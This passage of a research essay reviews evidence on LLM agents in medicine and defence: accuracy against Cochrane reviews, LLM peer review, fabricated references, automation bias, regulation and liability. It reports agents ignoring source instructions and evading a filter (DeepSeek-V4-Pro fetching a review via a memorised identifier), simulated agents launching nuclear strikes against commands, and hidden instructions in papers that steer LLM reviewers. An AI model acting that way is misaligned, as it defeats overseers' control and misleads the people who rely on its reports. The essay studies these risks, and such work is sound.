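|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| OpenEvidence | – | 0.522 | – |
| Google AI Overview | – | 0.384 | – |

When the answers were blocked, Claude did barely better with web access than from memory, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini did worse with web access than without it. A later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 under the same restriction.

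Precision is the share of an agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share it contradicts. If a review supports six of ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A true fact that the review does not mention lowers the score, so the agents' scores do not mean that two-thirds of what they wrote was wrong. Judging whether a review supports a fact is also difficult, and two doctors who labelled the same facts agreed only 69 per cent of the time. Submitting the review's own conclusion scores 0.95, but nobody has measured what a second team of experts would score.

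Depending on the system, 45 to 84 per cent of the answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, which is more worrying than the averages. The researchers read 20 logs and found that agents had usually located relevant studies but drawn the wrong conclusions from them. In 18 of the logs, the agent made errors such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firm or inventing the size of an effect.

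### Looking up the answer

Some agents looked up the Cochrane reviews against instructions, so Jung and colleagues put a filter between the agents and the web. It removed Cochrane's pages, other pages that mentioned Cochrane or the review's title, and search results newer than the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still retrieved one review by requesting it from a different database with an identifier it had memorised. The researchers then blocked that route too.

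Jung connects this behaviour with evaluation awareness, but an agent could look for a Cochrane review without suspecting a test, because such a review is often the best source on a medical question. A patient would want her agent to find it. The concern is that the agents ignored an instruction about which sources to use. A hospital might have good reason to give a similar instruction, such as keeping an agent from relying on a guideline that its specialists had rejected.

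Even when a tool found the review, its answer could be wrong. Google's AI Overview and AI Mode had full access to the web, but 56 and 59 per cent of their answers, respectively, contradicted the review at least once, a slightly higher share than OpenEvidence's. A doctor who wants to know a treatment's effect would often be safer reading the review's one-paragraph conclusion.

### How much reviewing LLMs do

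Peer review should catch both invented references and overstated conclusions, but many reviewers now use LLMs. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53 per cent of reviewers said they used AI. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, that about 21 per cent of the reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. The estimate has not been peer reviewed and may be too high, because detectors often label reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished as AI-written.

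The best evidence comes from an experiment at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, which received 24,661 papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). One rule banned LLMs entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser rule admitted using one in a way it forbade.

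The choice of rule made almost no difference to the outcome. About 27 per cent of papers were accepted under each rule, average scores were nearly identical, and reviews under the looser rule were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer. Roughly 23 per cent of reviewers under the ban used an LLM anyway, compared with 92 per cent under the looser rule, which would shrink any measured effect of LLM use by about 30 per cent. Even allowing for that, the effect on decisions was tiny. But this does not show that either group reviewed well, because both could have missed the same errors.

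### Do LLM reviewers find errors?

Human reviewers did poorly in the few direct tests. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. This is evidence for using LLMs as an extra check, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would detect flaws in general or raise false alarms on sound papers. The auditor described earlier, which looked for flaws in the work of AI scientist systems, did no better than chance when it had only the paper.

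Fichtl and colleagues measured how many of the problems raised by human reviewers also appear in LLM reviews. They used 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 31 from the journal Nature Communications, in the versions the reviewers had seen. GPT-5 raised 46 per cent of the concerns they classed as essential and 12 per cent of the minor ones. On the ICLR papers, it raised 52 per cent of all the weaknesses people had found, while one human reviewer typically raised 27 per cent of those found by the others.

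GPT-5 achieved this mostly by raising more concerns, with a median of 36 per review compared with 11 in human reviews. Its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of concerns. A long list can still be useful to an editor who has time to sort it, but it may make a fatal flaw harder for an overworked editor to spot.

LLMs were much worse at deciding what to publish. Human reviewers gave the ICLR papers an average of 4.3 out of 10, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both gave 7.9. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human ones (0.62), but the other two models scored accepted and rejected papers almost the same, so a journal that followed their recommendations would have had almost no filter. Authors can also manipulate LLM reviewers by hiding instructions in a paper's text, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that such instructions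 have appeared in published papers.

Human judgement is an imperfect standard, however. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference that showed how much whether a paper is accepted depends on which reviewers it gets. An LLM that disagrees with a panel may therefore sometimes be right. But random disagreement between human reviewers cannot explain why all three models scored papers so much higher than people did.

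### How journals and conferences responded

In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues looked up the rules for reviewers at 63 conferences on AI and related fields and at 48 leading medical journals.

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | Conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Most journals that allow reviewers some use of AI forbid them to upload the confidential manuscript. This protects authors, but it rules out most of the checks an LLM would be useful for, unless the journal runs the model itself. The AAAI conference ran one itself in 2026, giving every paper in its main programme one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones.

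Bans are hard to enforce. ICML put watermarks in its PDFs that could reveal when a reviewer had fed a paper to an LLM. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, the organisers flagged about 1 per cent of all reviews and rejected 497 papers by the reviewers responsible. In the survey, far more reviewers admitted breaking the ban, though some may have used an LLM only on their own text, which a watermark would not reveal. The rejections must have affected many co-authors who had no part in the offending reviews.

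A less punitive approach is to have the LLM criticise the review instead of the paper. In a trial at ICLR 2025 covering more than 20,000 reviews, 27 per cent of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Kim and colleagues report that the revised reviews were longer and that blinded assessors found them more informative. The reviewer still has to read the paper and judge it, so a model's tendency to overrate papers does less harm.

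Sabine Kleinert, who leads research integrity for The Lancet's journals, told National Business Daily in July that the journals reject a paper when they find inappropriate hallucinated references, even if they had already decided to accept it. The journals use automated screening, but she said current tools cannot reliably catch the most realistic fake references. Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties, because an author may have copied a false reference from a database or reference manager without using an LLM.

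Authors are responsible for both copied errors and invented references, but one copied error is weak evidence that the rest of a paper is unsound. Several invented references in one list are a much better reason to reject it. They are also easier to detect. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, only 5 per cent of papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77 per cent of those with four or more. A journal could run the check at submission and ask the author to produce each flagged paper. This would take an honest author a few minutes and remove most invented references before anyone relied on them.

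### When another agent finds the error

Errors that survive peer review can spread. According to Hindustan Times' *Fake citations surged 12-fold since 2023*, Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the invented references and that some appear in systematic reviews. When his team did the audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. The rate of invented references was 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other papers, which is unfortunate because clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

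Fraudulent papers written to order by "paper mills" can enter the evidence that governments cite. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified 17 systematic reviews that each cited such papers at least three times. The US government cited one of these reviews in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attacks. The rule may still be right, since it did not necessarily depend on the fraudulent papers.

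Software that checks references can also miss an invented one once other papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for research, that match no publication and exist only because other papers cite them. An agent that checked a reference by searching for its title there could find the entry and conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so their count will miss the invented references that are cited most often.

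There is little sign so far that models learn invented references and repeat them. Topaz and colleagues gave models the 50 passages that had been published with an invented reference, and the models that invented a reference nearly always produced a different one. However, those models were working from memory, and an agent that searches the web could find an existing invented reference and cite it. No one has published a count of how often this happens.

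The safest rule for an agent is to rely only on sources it can open, and to take each finding from the source itself instead of from another paper's summary. A triage agent following this rule would have discarded the fever article's invented reference because there was nothing to open. It would also have found the words "low-risk" in the original trial, but would still have had to apply them correctly to the caller.

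## Whether human oversight makes up for these risks

Developers and officials often answer worries about agents by promising that a person will approve each decision. Army Cyber Command says that a human remains in the loop for every task it gives its agents, and people keep the decision on targets in the Pentagon's agent network. Similarly, if a triage agent is about to advise a woman with a dangerous fever to rest, a nurse could read the advice first and stop it. The claim that such approval makes an untrustworthy agent safe to use has four premises:

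1. The person can see the error.
2. She has time to look for it.
3. She is inclined to disagree when the agent is wrong.
4. She has the authority to stop the action.

An error gets through if any of these four conditions fails. Even if each held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop only about 66 per cent of errors (0.9 to the fourth power).

### Seeing the error

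In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary-care doctors checked AI-written replies to 18 patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. For each of the four, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited and that 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Omissions are especially hard to catch because everything in the draft may be true.

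Reviewers also miss errors that they would have made themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a model (not an LLM) that helps pathologists diagnose lung tissue. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120. In 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model's help, so most of the matches probably weren't due to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Cases that mislead the model often mislead the expert too, so a reviewer may be least useful when the model is wrong.

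### Time to look

Careful checking uses up some of the time an agent is supposed to save. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2025 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. If a nurse has to approve 240 calls in an eight-hour shift, she has two minutes for each, including opening the patient's record. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

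Time pressure may make the mistakes people make by following an AI's wrong advice worse, but not more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), they dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. They did this about as often with time pressure as without it, but these estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. That difference could be due to chance, because there were only 38 such cases.

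In defence, agents and similar tools reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 were probably not checking targets, so scrutiny may have fallen by less than the number of staff.

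### Doctors who received wrong advice

The most direct test of whether doctors resist bad advice is a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The researchers recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

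Doctors offered unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

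Doctors should find it fairly easy to distrust an adviser that is wrong half the time, so they might be even less suspicious of a model that rarely makes mistakes. Planted errors may also differ from a model's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, instead showed doctors a model's unaltered answers. They built CORA, an agent that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, read CORA's answer and sources, and could then change their own answer.

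CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, but its errors were more persuasive when doctors thought its citations supported them. When doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions.

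CORA was wrong in 92 of the paper's 736 cases, and the doctors who reviewed its answers ended up right in 31 of those. But they also ended up wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right, which left 128 errors after review, 36 more than if they had accepted every answer. The questions came from public exam-style datasets that the model may have seen in training, so CORA would probably have a smaller advantage with real patients. Still, the results show that reviewers who disagree too readily with a good system can add more errors than they correct.

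In other trials too, doctors using an LLM were not clearly better than the LLM alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 is now an old model. In a 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium*, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but the combination was again not clearly better than the AI alone.

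Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI advice. In a 2023 experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier study in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether researchers labelled it as human or AI advice.

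Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them in a trial with 72 doctors trained to use AI. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations again contained planted errors in three of six cases. Doctors who saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Three other LLMs from different families supplied the ratings, so part of the benefit came from a second automated check rather than greater human vigilance. The ratings would presumably help less with errors that all the models share.

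There is some evidence that doctors in real clinics still make their own judgments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had first talked to a chatbot from those of other doctors. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but they could have ignored them, and the trial did not test how doctors responded to wrong advice.

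### When the model checks the clinician

The best field evidence for LLMs in medicine comes from having an LLM check clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make their own decisions and an LLM reviews what they enter in the record, showing a red alert if it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without this tool over 39,849 visits. Those with it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* notes that the study was a preprint and that OpenAI funded it.

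An independent team then led a randomised trial in the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians in 2025. Experts more often judged the diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Few patients did badly in either group, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

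Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the LLM's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent and partly in 57 per cent. The experts considered 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. The clinicians readily disagreed with the LLM, but often when its advice was good.

This arrangement has an advantage over approving an agent's output, because the clinician has examined the patient and formed a view before the LLM comments. If the model misses something, she is no worse off than without it. The benefit would disappear if clinicians became careless because they expected the model to catch their mistakes. It is also absent when an agent takes a call alone, before any clinician has spoken to the patient.

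### Officers and cadets

Military evidence is much thinner. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The probability that they changed it after advice from an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more inclined to accept its advice. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake.

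Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations, and the comparison group after 23 per cent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them.

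The researchers suggest that military education helps, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. Members of the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had good reason to take advice. Neither experiment involved an LLM, and an LLM's fluent argument for striking a target could be more persuasive than a one-word label. There appears to be no published experiment in which serving officers check an LLM's recommendations, some of which are wrong.

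Officers can also be too sceptical of automated systems. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The authority to stop an action

A person may have the authority to overrule a system but seldom use it. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, killing three people. The automated system made the first error, but the units also routinely left it on its automatic settings. A hospital could create a similar habit by asking nurses to write a justification whenever they overrule an agent but not when they approve its decisions.

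An agent can also ignore a refusal. Fujimoto and Benz point to the simulations described earlier, in which some agents launched nuclear strikes against a superior's commands. Instructing an agent to wait for approval is therefore not enough. The scaffold should block each consequential tool call until a person approves it, and the agent should have no other way to carry out the action.

### What a single case cannot show

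Even a reviewer with unlimited time and authority can catch only some of the problems described in earlier sections. She has a reasonable chance of detecting deception if she has the logs. For example, if an agent says it checked a patient's blood count but the log shows that the search failed, she can spot the discrepancy without comparing other cases.

Human reviewers cannot detect unpredictability from a single answer, because it does not show whether the agent would answer the same way again. A nurse may notice that the advice is wrong without realising that another run might have produced different advice.

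Human review can fail to remove bias. Suppose an agent refers 29 per cent of homeless patients with bowel trouble for a mental-health assessment, but only 20 per cent of other patients with the same symptoms. Each referral might be defensible, since many patients with bowel trouble are anxious. A doctor who rejects only indefensible referrals would approve them all, and the nine-point gap would remain. Her approval might make the gap harder to challenge, because every referral would appear to be her own clinical judgement.

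To find these problems, someone has to look across many cases, rerunning a sample and comparing how the agent treats different groups. An organisation could run these checks without having a person approve every decision, and would still need them if a person did.

### How many errors get through

Suppose an agent makes N decisions and is wrong in a share e of them. The reviewer catches and corrects a share d of the errors, so the number that get through is

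N × e × (1 − d)

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions.

| Agent's error rate | Errors made | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| 2% | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| 2% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 2% | 200 | 22% | 156 |

If the agent improves from 90 to 98 per cent accuracy and the reviewer stays equally alert, the number of errors that reach patients falls from 50 to 10. But if she sees so few mistakes that she starts to catch only half of them, the number rises to 100, twice the original 50. The last row uses the rate at which the lung pathologists reached the right diagnosis when the model was wrong.

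There is evidence that attention falls this way. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. However, no study has measured how far a clinician's attention falls as an LLM improves, so the drop from 95 to 50 per cent is only an illustration. The effect is also limited, because a reviewer can't miss 50 errors if the agent makes only 40 in 10,000 decisions.

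The formula leaves out correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules. If she overrules only 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions in the third row, she adds 98 errors to the 100 she missed. The total is 198, almost the same as the 200 the agent would have made unsupervised. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are more dangerous than the ones she adds.

A hospital can measure how alert its reviewers are by occasionally inserting a known error and checking whether they stop it. Airport security services already do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. These tests would give the hospital its own value of d, but it would have to make sure that no planted error could reach a patient.

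### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring all four premises. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not set a minimum time for each decision or require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

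These duties also do not apply yet. They would have begun to take effect in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency triage of patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

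In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is generally not a device if it does not analyse medical images or signals and clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, is stricter about urgent decisions because a clinician may have no time for such a review. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, such as a triage agent that tells callers to rest.

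This exemption assumes that a clinician who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong, which the trials call into question. It is also unclear what counts as the "basis" of an LLM's recommendation, since the reasoning an agent displays may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every strike. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it largely leaves out software that only recommends targets or courses of action to a human who formally makes the decision. An LLM agent used this way could still greatly influence the use of force.

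International texts address automation bias more directly but are not binding. According to Kahn and colleagues, by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration under which states should train users of military AI so as to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect and correct this bias.

Meeting formal requirements does not ensure that oversight works. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that hospitals whose AI tools failed had carried out risk assessments and obtained ethics approvals, but their staff did not understand the tools well enough to judge whether they were working. Her explanation fits the Pakistani trial only in part, because those doctors had training and still accepted wrong advice.

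### Who answers for the harm

A doctor who approves an agent's wrong advice is usually liable for a resulting injury if a reasonably careful colleague would have rejected the advice. The hospital may also be liable, either for the doctor's negligence or for its own negligence in choosing the agent or leaving her too little time to check the advice. A claim against the developer is harder in the United States, where courts have not settled when software counts as a product. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a new EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault.

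The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. A nurse with two minutes per call is in this position if the hospital treats her approval as proof that the advice was safe. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for errors a careful nurse could have caught in that time, and the hospital for the rest.

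Some harm may still leave nobody liable. A doctor may check carefully and miss an error that most of her colleagues would also have missed, while the hospital chose a well-tested agent and the developer disclosed its error rate accurately. None of them was negligent, and an occasional wrong answer may not count as a defect. A no-fault fund, like those some countries have for vaccine injuries, could compensate the patient. Harm from bias is also hard to prove. Discrimination law may forbid such bias, but a patient who received worse advice because she was homeless would need records of many other patients to show it.

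In war, a commander remains responsible for an attack that software recommended, and must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who honestly believed a false recommendation has probably not committed one, even if civilians died. The state is responsible under international law for unlawful acts by its forces, but victims' families can seldom enforce this in court, and contractors who supplied the software often have legal protections.

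Investigators would also need to know what part the software played, which officials have not specified for Maven's use against Iran. Without a record of what the system recommended, what evidence the officer saw and how long she had to decide, investigators can't tell whether the fault lay with her, the software or superiors who gave her too little time.
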